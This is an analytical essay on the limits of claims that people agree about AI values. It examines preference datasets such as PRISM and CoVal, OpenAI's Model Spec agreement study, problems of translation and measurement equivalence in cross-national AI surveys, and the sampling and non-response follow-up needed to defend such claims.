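*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset Anthropic published from this work has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. If everyone's view on a question is settled, asking the same 115 people again adds no information, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Only one person judged each prompt, so the dataset can't show whether a second person would have chosen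 differently.

Developers disclose much less in later documents. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, but not how many people made them or who they were. Chalkidis found nothing about hiring annotators for GPT-4, its successors up to GPT-5, or any Gemma or Qwen model. For recent Claude models, Anthropic says only that it works with several data companies. Developers may disclose less partly because they rely less on people than they used to. The Llama and Qwen teams have acknowledged that most of their training data for this stage comes from AI models.

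### Two datasets designed to record differences

Some public datasets make it easier to see who preferred what. The best known are PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built at Meta.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Recruitment | Prolific, at £9 an hour | A data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour |
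| Countries | People born in 75 countries | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Languages | Almost entirely English | 66% of comparisons in other languages |
| Representativeness | UK and US samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, with some skew | A subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
| People per prompt | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

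PRISM covers more countries, but everyone in it reads English and does online tasks for money. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that PRISM's participants came from only one African country and two South American ones. Community Alignment's annotators could use their own languages, but more than a third of them fall outside the balanced subset. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling even that subset representative, because they did not match it by education or region. Both datasets also have the weaknesses of opt-in panels.

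PRISM's participants chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and rated responses from 21 language models. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when compared with three others chosen at random. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but not a majority.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people pick a model for everyone. Compared with the choice of a representative 100, the choice of 100 white people tended to suit the US sample as a whole slightly better but non-white participants less well. A good average result can therefore hide a worse result for a minority.

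#### When all the responses are alike

Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot for comfort. Some people would want it to mention their faith, and others would want a secular answer. If all four responses are secular, religious annotators can only choose the one they find best written. The dataset then records their votes for secular comfort, and the two groups appear to agree. Similar responses can also make people appear to disagree, because those who would be happy with either of two responses may split evenly between them.

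Zhang and colleagues tested how often this is likely to happen. They had YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the five countries, matching each sample to the national population, and showed each person 20 everyday prompts. Most prompts concerned two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. For each prompt, people could choose a response from either end of a scale, a balanced response or an ordinary one from a Llama model.

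People's average positions clustered around the balanced response, but many people in every country were clearly to one side or the other. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the human participants fell within the models' range. Each person's position on a scale is based on only a handful of prompts, so some of the human spread is probably chance and the real mismatch may be smaller.

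The sets of responses that annotators would see provide more direct evidence. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a traditional one. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They then tried to fine-tune models towards each end of the two scales. Fine-tuning on ordinary responses, including PRISM's original ones from 21 models, had little effect. Models fine-tuned on the more varied responses expressed the intended values better than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

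Community Alignment therefore uses varied responses. But a model writes them, and annotators may reject a view because the model expressed it badly.

### OpenAI's claim that people "largely agree"

In August 2025, OpenAI announced that people around the world "largely agree" with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The study behind this claim, reported in *Collective alignment* (2025), had about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States.

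OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 invented prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices, but they did not review the Spec itself. AI models wrote all the responses. To vary them, OpenAI had a model describe different views of the ideal answer and then write responses to fit those views.

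To measure agreement, OpenAI also gave GPT-5 Thinking the Spec and had it rank the same four responses. On average, participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. OpenAI doesn't explain exactly what it counted as agreement. If it compared the rankings pair by pair, random guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

The 80% measures how closely participants matched the model, not how closely they matched one another. It could mean that four in five participants matched the model on every pair, or that all of them matched it on four-fifths of the pairs and differed from it on the rest. In the second case, the participants would be unanimous, and the Spec would contain rules that all of them reject.

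The model had also learned from human preference data, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have ranked the responses much as people do even without the Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the same model rank the responses with no Spec, or with a very different one. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be poor evidence that people support the Spec.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Where participants disagreed with the Spec, OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes. Internal reviewers adopted some of these, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the drafts reflected what they had meant. It focused on preferences that participants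 shared and left the disagreements among them for future research, although it recognised that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

#### The criteria behind the rankings

Some of those disagreements are visible in a dataset that OpenAI researchers released five months later. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) explain in *CoVal* that participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good response, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so each added criterion had only one rating, from the person who wrote it. If someone wrote that the response should quote statistics and rated this 9, the criterion's average rating was 9.

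The scoring rule only partly allows for this. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated scores only twice as high as one with the same rating from its author alone.

The researchers released two versions of the data. CoVal-full has around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including many that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core keeps at most four highly rated and compatible criteria for each prompt, and it leaves out both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among participants.

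The researchers also tested the scores on new responses, with 982 people. When two responses had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. But when the researchers first averaged everyone's rankings into a single order, the scores matched that order for about 75% of pairs. The scores look more accurate in the second comparison largely because averaging hides individual disagreement with the group.

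Hitzig and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's models "largely concord" with the preferences of the people surveyed. They explain that, for CoVal-core, this means a model generally meets two of the four criteria, which is less agreement than "largely" suggests.

### When the same person disagrees with themselves

Some of the disagreement in these datasets may not reflect different values. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One PRISM participant saw the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

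The researchers also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Most people were more consistent. For prompts with equivalent meanings, 71% of paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

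Removing the least consistent annotators as "noisy" can change what the majority appears to think, though a developer might reasonably want to do so. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

It is hard to know which verdicts are closer to people's real views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers often come from people who have no settled opinion, and note that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. But someone who rates almost everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter might keep more strict annotators than lenient ones even if the strict ones are no more thoughtful. The researchers found that age, politics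 and similar traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't exclude mainly one demographic group. They leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### What people ask for in their own words

Before rating any responses, PRISM participants wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded all 1,500 answers and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, the most common request. No other value exceeded 23%.

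The same people seemed to agree much more when Kirk and colleagues asked them directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average. Many of those who did not mention truthfulness presumably took it for granted. But they rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 on average, and their answers varied widely.

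Participants who asked for truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular or politically incorrect. One participant asked a model whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed its accurate replies as propaganda. A low rating from that person would count against accuracy, even if they sincerely wanted the truth.

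People can also miss mistakes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases, the participant chose the response with the most errors. The sample is tiny, but it shows how people who want accuracy can end up training a model to be less accurate.

Of the 229 participants who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. These percentages are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Many participants attached conditions that a choice between two responses can't record, such as that a model should never sound human unless the user asks for it.

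### Does a default need a consensus?

Developers can reply that a chatbot has to answer somehow. If 60 people in 100 prefer response A, making A the default will please more of them than B would, and the developer need not pretend that the other 40 agree. The InstructGPT researchers took roughly this position, writing that their model had been fitted to what one group wanted and not to "human values" in any wider sense. Hitzig and colleagues likewise say they do not claim that CoVal perfectly represents what everyone wants. OpenAI offers personalisation partly because it expects that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone.

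This is a good defence of using preference data for training. Even Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on a weak preference can be defensible. But the response with the most votes is not always the best default. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and rate it 5 points higher than B on PRISM's 100-point scale, while the other 40 rate it 50 points lower. A wins the vote, but B's average rating is 17 points higher. Personalisation helps the minority only if they know about it and the product lets them change the behaviour they dislike.

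The defence also doesn't cover developers who make claims about people in general. Chalkidis found that Anthropic described its training as a way to align Claude "with human values", and that Alibaba's Qwen team wrote of "harmony with human values". OpenAI's announcement that people "largely agree" with the Model Spec also goes beyond its evidence. The study supports only the narrower claim that about 1,000 people who could read English ranked a set of AI-written responses much as GPT-5 did when it applied the Spec.

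## Does agreement survive translation?

Everyone in OpenAI's study could read English, which most of the world's people can't. A claim about the whole world has to draw on documents and survey answers in many languages. A translated word may have a different meaning, a question may measure something else in another country, and people may use answer scales differently, so that one person's 5 expresses the same view as another's 4. Any of these problems can make agreement look stronger or weaker than it is.

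### One Chinese word for "safety" and "security"

English-speaking engineers mostly use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attackers. Chinese engineers have long used one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues that this causes confusion in fields from car software to AI governance. It proposes keeping *anquan* mainly for safety and using *anbao* for security. But laws and standards would keep their titles, so reviewers would still see the ambiguous word in official documents.

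Translators of the same document may choose different English words. In June 2019 a Chinese government expert committee issued eight principles for governing AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), from a Stanford University project, has "safe/secure". The news site TechNode (2019) used both "safe, controllable" and "security and controllability" in one article. Neither translation is wrong, but a reviewer with separate categories for safety and security might count the document under one, the other or both, depending on which English text they found.

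*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the vocabulary of American, European and Chinese AI policy. It translates *anquan* as "safety" and counts 196 uses in the Chinese texts. Some of these presumably concern hackers or national security, which an English text would call "security". The distinction matters because the paper studies how governments come to treat AI as a security issue.

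"Controllable" may mean different things to Chinese and European readers. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which questions the presumed consensus on AI principles, pairs the Chinese "safe and controllable" with the European Union's "technical robustness and safety". A European engineer would probably take "controllable" to mean that an operator can stop or correct the system. In China the phrase also belongs to a wider political vocabulary. In a note on its translation of a Chinese industry alliance's draft pledge, New America says that "secure/safe and controllable" ties the pledge to broader trends in Chinese digital governance. A Chinese and a European document could therefore appear to agree on "control" when the Chinese one is partly about the state's power over the technology.

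### What "harmony" asks for

*China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the first of the eight Chinese principles as "harmony and human-friendly". TechNode gives it as "harmony and friendliness". It is hard to tell from either version what a developer should do. A commentator in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) similarly wrote "Whatever that means" about a Chinese norm that promotes harmony between people and machines.

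Other Chinese texts use "harmony" in several ways. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* describes a set of principles, developed under the researcher Yi Zeng, in which people and machines should live in harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. In the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, "harmony and cooperation" refers to cooperation in governing AI. China's 2026 rules on ethics reviews list harmony as a general aim alongside fairness, justice and safety, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

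A reviewer using the categories of Jobin and colleagues could put these passages under solidarity, which covers social cohesion, or under beneficence, or could leave them out. If the Chinese drafters meant social cohesion and the reviewer left the passages out, the count would omit their agreement with European drafters who asked for the same thing.

Zeng's principles could also lead to the opposite error. They include the idea that AI itself should have privacy. A coder searching for "privacy" might count this as support for the principle in European guidelines, which is about people's privacy.

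### How a passage on consent was reversed

An accurate translation doesn't prevent later mistakes. One example is a contrast that Corrêa and colleagues take from the Fjeld review, between a Chinese white paper and an Indian discussion paper. In their summary, the Chinese paper lets AI go beyond what people have consented to share.

The Chinese drafters wrote nearly the opposite of what the summary reports. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) renders the passage as "we should begin regulating the use of AI" that could infer more than citizens agreed to disclose. The Chinese verb, 规制 (*guizhi*), means to regulate or restrain, so the translation is sound and the error is in the summary.

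The Indian paper relies on better-informed consent, but the Chinese drafters thought consent was not enough and wanted rules that directly govern how data is collected and used. They also warned that officials might misuse personal data. Both documents are meant to protect people, but they differ on how much of that protection can come from an individual's agreement. The mistaken summary presents this difference as a dispute over whether people need protection at all.

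DigiChina translated only excerpts of the white paper, so a reviewer who coded that English version would also miss any value that appears only in the untranslated parts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the full English text as *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*. Some translators also warn against relying too heavily on their work. *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), a translation of Chinese guidance by the European standards project SESEC, carries a notice that the Chinese version prevails wherever the two differ.

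### When equal scores hide different views

Survey researchers also have to translate abstract principles. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia about principles for AI systems. "Beneficence" became 仁爱, roughly "benevolence", in Chinese and *Gemeinwohl*, "the common good", in German. Someone could value benevolence and still distrust appeals to the common good. Any difference between the Chinese and German ratings might therefore come from the respondents' values or from the translation, and any match might be a coincidence.

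A simple model separates what people think from how they answer:

score = intercept + loading × underlying view

The *loading* is how much the score rises when the underlying view rises by one point. The *intercept* raises or lowers everyone's score by the same amount, for instance because the translated statement is easier to agree with.

Suppose the loading is 1 in two countries, but the intercept is 0 in the first and −0.4 in the second.

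| Underlying view in each country | Scores | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 3.4 | 3.0 and 3.0 | They agree, although they differ |
| 3.4 and 3.4 | 3.4 and 3.0 | They differ, although they agree |

A low loading can hide disagreement within a country. If half the people hold a view of 1 and the other half hold a view of 5, a question with a loading of 0.5 and an intercept of 1.5 gives scores of 2 and 4, so the country looks half as divided as it is.

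*Measurement equivalence* means that a question measures the same thing on the same scale in different languages or groups. Researchers usually test it with several questions on one subject, in three steps:

- *Configural equivalence* means that the same questions belong together in every group.
- *Metric equivalence* means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how strongly attitudes are linked, such as whether people who see benefits in AI also support its military use.
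- *Scalar equivalence* means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers safely compare averages.

### What happened in nine countries

In early 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 internet users in nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

The researchers fitted the model with more and more restrictions and measured its fit on an index where 1 is perfect. By convention, a restriction doesn't hold if it lowers the index by more than 0.010. Making the loadings equal lowered it by only 0.002, but making the intercepts equal lowered it by another 0.015, so the scale had metric but not scalar equivalence. When the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses, the drop from making the intercepts equal was 0.009, just inside the limit. They advise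 readers to treat the national averages as approximate. China's average was 5.39 and the United Kingdom's was 4.61, and some of that gap may come from the questionnaire.

A safer finding is that respondents in all nine countries gave their lowest rating to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. This compares answers within each country, so anything that shifts all of a country's answers equally cancels out. But it establishes only a shared ranking. The average rating for such a system was 3.89 in the United Kingdom, just below the middle of the scale, and 4.98 in China, well above it. To claim that both publics reject these weapons, or that both accept them, one would need to compare levels, which requires scalar equivalence.

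The same survey shows how a question can change meaning between countries even with a perfect translation. Respondents rated their trust in the United States, China and Russia, and the researchers averaged the three answers. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how closely answers go together, was only 0.30 in China, compared with 0.58 to 0.78 in the other eight countries. Chinese respondents were rating their own country as one of the three powers, and they gave it 6.17 out of 7. Their average therefore mixes trust in foreign powers with feelings about their own country, while a German's average measures only trust in foreign powers.

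Another statement was that AI will help political parties communicate with voters. Chinese respondents agreed fairly strongly, at 5.04, although China has no competitive national elections. They may have been thinking of other countries, or of their own ruling party's messages to the public. A British respondent would more likely have thought of an election campaign.

Other recent studies provide less evidence of equivalence. *Conditional Values* (2026) covers AI attitudes in 24 samples. Its results hardly changed when the analysis used only topics with enough answers in every country, and changed somewhat more when it used only the 16 samples whose fieldwork began in 2024. The paper acknowledges that these checks do not show that its questions work the same way across languages. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* reports that its attitude questions were internally consistent, but questions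 can be consistent within each country and still have different intercepts across countries.

### How a milder translation can hide agreement

Jungherr and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in German. Translators at the polling company Ipsos translated it into English, then worked from the English version for the other languages. One German statement was that AI *will* destroy many jobs and lead to high unemployment, but in English it became that AI "is likely to cause" widespread job displacement and unemployment, which is easier to agree with. The translation also softened the statement about AI as a threat to humanity, changing "will" to "could". Two other statements about risk stayed much the same.

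| Risk | Wording | Germany | United Kingdom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Stronger in German | 4.49 | 5.36 | 0.87 |
| Threat to humanity | Stronger in German | 5.03 | 5.60 | 0.57 |
| Losing control over our lives | Similar | 5.05 | 5.34 | 0.29 |
| Manipulation of voters | Similar | 5.11 | 5.28 | 0.17 |

British respondents agreed more than Germans did with all four statements, but the average gap was 0.72 points where the German wording was stronger and 0.23 where the wording was similar. About half a point of apparent disagreement may therefore come from translation. The French version also had the milder wording, and the gaps between France and Germany follow the same pattern. Four statements is a small sample, and Germans might have other reasons to worry less about jobs. Still, someone who saw only the first row might conclude that Germans and Britons differ sharply over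 job losses when their views may be fairly close.

The answer scale also changed. In Taiwan it ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but in mainland China it ran from "strongly oppose" (强烈反对) to "strongly endorse" (强烈赞同). Someone who expects AI to cause unemployment, and hates the idea, might "oppose" the statement that it will. This would lower the scores for risks and could raise those for benefits. Mainland respondents did score lower than Taiwanese respondents on all four risks and higher on all four benefits. They may be more optimistic about AI, but we can't tell from the survey how much of the difference comes from optimism and how much from the labels.

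### People who agree with everything

Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and this *agreement bias* is stronger in some countries than in others. It raises the item intercepts, and if it raises them all by the same amount, the usual test of scalar equivalence won't detect it, because the result looks the same as a population whose average view is higher.

Researchers can look for agreement bias by including statements that contradict each other. Jungherr and colleagues asked whether war is sometimes necessary to protect one's country's interests and whether military force is never justified. On a seven-point scale, exactly opposite answers would add up to 8. The average answers add up to 8.43 for British respondents and 9.87 for Taiwanese respondents, so the Taiwanese respondents agreed more with the two statements overall.

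If agreement bias caused the whole excess, it added about 0.2 points to each British answer and 0.9 to each Taiwanese answer. Subtracting these amounts from the scores for AI's benefits and risks changes the comparison considerably.

| | United Kingdom | Taiwan | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits, as reported | 4.37 | 5.00 | 0.63 |
| Benefits, adjusted | 4.16 | 4.07 | 0.09 |
| Risks, as reported | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |
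| Risks, adjusted | 5.18 | 4.19 | 0.99 |

In the reported results, the two publics are fairly close on risks and further apart on benefits. The adjustment reverses this. It is probably too large, because people in Taiwan could sincerely agree with both statements if the first made them think of defending the island and the second made them think of an attack on it. But even half the adjustment would bring the two publics about as close on benefits as they first appeared to be on risks.

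Willingness to answer also varies by country. "Cannot assess" made up 6.6% of responses to the military questions in China and 28.5% in France, so the French average leaves out many people who might have picked a number in a country where people admit uncertainty less often.

### Anchoring vignettes

Another remedy is to ask everyone to rate the same imaginary people. Suppose a survey asks respondents how much say they have over the way companies use AI on them, from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). It also asks the same question about Ana, who can switch off the AI features on her phone but can't stop her employer from using AI to grade her work. A description like Ana's is called an *anchoring vignette*.

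If people in one country typically give Ana a 2 and people in another give her a 4, they are using the scale differently. In the first country, someone who gives themselves a 3 feels better off than Ana, while in the second, someone who gives themselves a 3 feels worse off. An average of 3 in both countries would hide that difference.

The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues, who introduced the method, used it to compare how much say people in China and Mexico had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own influence higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed once the researchers took the vignettes into account.

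The method assumes that people judge Ana by the standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands her situation the same way. The second assumption requires a good translation, and even with one it may fail where employers rarely grade workers with software, since respondents there might find Ana's position hard to imagine.

### Back-translation and team translation

In *back-translation*, one person translates a questionnaire, another translates the result back, and the researchers compare it with the original. This lets them look for mistakes in a language they can't read. But a clumsy word-for-word translation often closely matches the original when translated back. *Anquan* might be translated back as "safety" because the second translator guessed the intended meaning, even though respondents would think of hackers. Translating the French version of the Jungherr survey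 back into English also would not have revealed the softened statement about jobs, because the change happened earlier, between German and English.

The European Social Survey uses a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Two translators work independently, then review their versions with people who know the subject and survey design. An adjudicator settles any remaining disputes. The team tests the questions on members of the public and records the reasons for its choices.

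Disagreement between the translators is useful. If one writes "kindness" and the other "the common good", the team learns that "beneficence" has no obvious equivalent and can ask about something more concrete. The procedure takes more time and money than back-translation. It also doesn't replace a test of equivalence on the finished data, because everyone on the team can miss the same problem.

Ipsos followed part of the TRAPD procedure (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation) for Jungherr and colleagues. Linguists who had not worked on the translations reviewed them, but the pretest checked only the programming and the question order, not how people understood the questions. Gallup's interviews with 48 people about its draft AI questions are closer to what pretesting means in TRAPD.

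### Leaving the languages to a model

Machine translation can quickly supply one of the drafts for a team to discuss. Replacing the team with it is riskier, because a model translating *anquan* into English usually has to pick one word, just as a person does. Using the same model for back-translation weakens the check further. If the model habitually links "safety" with *anquan*, it may do so in both directions, and the match would be little evidence of what respondents understand.

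Language models can also classify answers without translating them first. Anthropic used Claude to do this for its interviews in 70 languages. Claude recorded concern about surveillance and privacy for 17% of interviewees in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. Most of this gap probably reflects what the interviewees said. If the real shares were equal, Claude would have caught only about four mentions in East Asia for every ten it caught in Western Europe, which seems unlikely for widely used languages such as Japanese and Korean. Claude also found more concern than average in East Asia about losing thinking skills and about losing meaning, so it wasn't missing worries there in general.

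Smaller gaps and results from less common languages call for more caution. In Central Asia, 17% of interviewees had no concerns about AI, compared with 8% in North America. If Claude asked weaker follow-up questions in Kazakh or Uzbek, or missed some of the worries people expressed, that could explain part of the difference.

Researchers can check how accurately a model codes answers in each language by having fluent speakers code a random sample, and can publish the model's accuracy for each language. An overall figure isn't enough because it can be high even when the model does badly in languages with few answers. If a model is right 98% of the time in languages that supply 95% of the answers, and 60% of the time in the other languages, its overall accuracy is still 96%.

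## What sampling would make a claim of consensus defensible?

Even with a well-translated question, researchers need answers from the right people, and who those people are depends on the claim. Researchers have to sample the public because it is too large to question in full, but they can often list all the institutions in a field and ask each one.

### Fixing a claim about the public

Suppose researchers want to claim that at least 75% of adults in each of 20 countries accept a rule requiring banks to tell customers when software has turned down their loan application. Before collecting any answers, the researchers should publish a plan that fixes the population, the exact question, the threshold and what counts as accepting the rule. Otherwise, if they found 72% support, they could decide afterwards that 70% was enough, or quietly drop the countries that fell short.

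Researchers also need to define "adults". The European Social Survey, an academic survey run in many countries, covers people in private homes, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. It excludes people in prisons and care homes, so a study of the same population could claim agreement only among adults in private homes. The claim would also apply only to the 20 countries, unless the researchers chose them at random from a longer list.

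The questions should cover specific cases as well as the principle, because Prothro and Grigg found consensus on general statements but not on specific ones. Researchers could ask people who accept the rule whether it should still apply if it helped fraudsters or made loans slightly more expensive. If 90% accept the rule and 80% of those stand by it in such cases, only 72% accept it in the stricter sense, and the claim fails on that figure. Researchers therefore have to state in the plan which figure the claim refers to.

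### Choosing people at random

An opt-in panel with quotas can match the population on age, sex and education, but Jerzy Neyman showed why such a match is not enough in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). He discusses two Italian statisticians, Gini and Galvani, who wanted to keep a sample of the 1921 census. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that seven averages would match those of the whole country. The seven averages did match, but averages of other characteristics often did not.

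Neyman called a sampling method representative only if researchers can calculate how often its results will be wrong, whatever the population is like. Random selection meets this condition. Hand-picked districts may give a perfect result, but Neyman attributed that to the investigator's intuition and good luck. He recommended *stratified random sampling*, in which researchers divide the population into groups, such as regions, and draw at random within each. A study of Polish workers followed his advice and drew 1,621 of 123,383 small districts from 113 groups. But it sampled existing census records, so nobody could refuse to take part.

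The specification for the latest round of the survey, European Social Survey (2024), illustrates what random selection in many countries involves. It requires random methods at every stage and bans quotas. It also forbids replacing people who don't respond, since a neighbour who happens to be at home may differ from the person who wasn't. Countries should preferably draw names from a population register. Those without one can use a list of addresses, and those without either can send staff to list the homes in selected areas. Interviewers must not make these lists themselves, because they might be tempted to leave out homes that are hard to reach.

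People without internet access need another way to answer. UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) describes the British approach. Interviewers visit half of the sample. The other half gets a letter with a link to the survey, then a paper questionnaire if they don't respond. If researchers assign people to the two halves at random, they can check whether people accept a rule more readily in front of an interviewer than on their own. Drawing addresses at random also stops fake respondents from simply signing up.

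### Calculating the number of answers

For a simple random sample and a result near 50%, a margin of error of *e* at the 95% level requires

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / *e*²

answers. A margin of 3 points (*e* = 0.03) takes 1,067.

Most real surveys need more answers than a simple random sample would, because interviewers visit several homes in one place and some answers are given more weight than others. The *design effect* is the variance of a result under the actual design, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. The European Social Survey's *ESS3 sampling guidelines* (2023) multiply the effective sample size by the design effect to find the number of interviews a country needs. With a design effect of 2, each country needs about 2,134 answers, and 20 countries together need about 42,700.

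A design effect of 2 is a reasonable guess. The New York Times and Siena College poll of June and July 2024 reported 1.22, but the uneven weights in Anthropic's survey of Americans imply about 1.9. Interviewing 11 people in each village would give 2 if neighbours were only slightly alike (an *r* of 0.1 in the formula for related documents).

For the claim to pass, the lower confidence limit has to be at least 75% in every country. The margin of error is about 2.5 points at this level of support, so each country needs a result of at least about 77.5%. If true support were 80% everywhere, each country would pass about 98% of the time, but all 20 would pass together only about two-thirds of the time, even though the claim was true. The European Social Survey asks most countries for an effective sample of 1,600, which would raise the chance of all 20 passing to about 97%.

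Researchers also shouldn't run the study in 20 countries and then announce a consensus in whichever ones passed. If true support were exactly 75% in all of them, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed by luck.

### Why a good margin is not enough

To get 2,134 answers at a 40% response rate, researchers have to select about 5,300 people in each country. That rate is ambitious but possible. By the end of January 2026, with two months of fieldwork left, the British part of the European Social Survey had reached 39% with web and paper questionnaires and 28% with interviewers.

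Suppose 90% of respondents in one country accept the rule. If nothing is known about the 60% who didn't respond, acceptance in the population could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, even though the margin of error is under 2 points and the result looks comfortably above the threshold. Even if every respondent accepted the rule, the lower bound would be only 40%, so no result at this response rate could establish the claim without an assumption about those who didn't respond.

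The claim holds only if at least 65% of non-responders accept the rule, since 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.75. As *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out, respondents' answers alone can't show whether non-responders are like them. More reminders may not help if they mostly bring in people similar to those who had already answered. The researchers have to get answers from some of the people who initially refused or didn't reply.

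### Following up the silent

Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a way to do this in 1946, which *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* describes. Researchers mail out a questionnaire, wait, and then send interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't return it. The answers from this *follow-up sample* stand for all the non-responders. If a share *r* responded at first, the estimate for the population is

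*r* × (agreement at first) + (1 − *r*) × (agreement in the follow-up)

This method gives an unbiased result if everyone in the follow-up answers. It concentrates money on a few hundred people, whom researchers can visit, pay or ask for only five minutes of their time.

*Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) reports a follow-up that came close. A survey of nurses in California and Pennsylvania had received more than 50,000 replies, but the response rates were only 27% and 39%. The researchers drew 1,300 non-responders at random, offered them money and sent a shorter questionnaire, and 91% answered.

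The non-responders differed demographically from the original respondents. In California, 10.6% of them were men, compared with 6.0% of the original respondents. But their opinions were mostly similar. Average job satisfaction, on a four-point scale, was 1.79 among California's non-responders and 1.83 among its original respondents, and ratings of the hospitals were practically identical. There were exceptions, such as more burnout among non-responders in Pennsylvania. Demographics are therefore poor evidence of whether respondents' opinions are representative, so a survey on AI values would need to check non-responders' opinions directly.

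In the bank example, researchers might pursue 500 non-responders in each country. If 450 answer in one country, 330 of them accept the rule, and the 50 who don't answer are counted as rejecting it, acceptance is 66%. With a design effect of 2, the margin is about 6 points, so the follow-up supports the assumption that at least 60% of non-responders accept the rule. The lower figure for the population rises from 36% to 72%, which is still short of 75%. If 360 had accepted instead, the lower figure would have been about 76%, and the claim would have passed in that country.

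Getting 450 out of 500 to answer is the hard part. *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* describes full response as unrealistic now that people and businesses are increasingly reluctant to take part. If only half of the follow-up sample answered, nothing would be known about 30% of the population, so the bounds would still be 30 percentage points apart.

### Testing the assumption that remains

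A *sensitivity analysis* shows how a result changes as the assumptions behind it change. If 80% of the non-responders in the example accept the rule, 84% of the population accepts it. If 70% of them do, the population figure is 78%, and if half do, it is 66%. Ignoring sampling error, the claim fails only if non-responders are more than 25 percentage points less favourable than responders.

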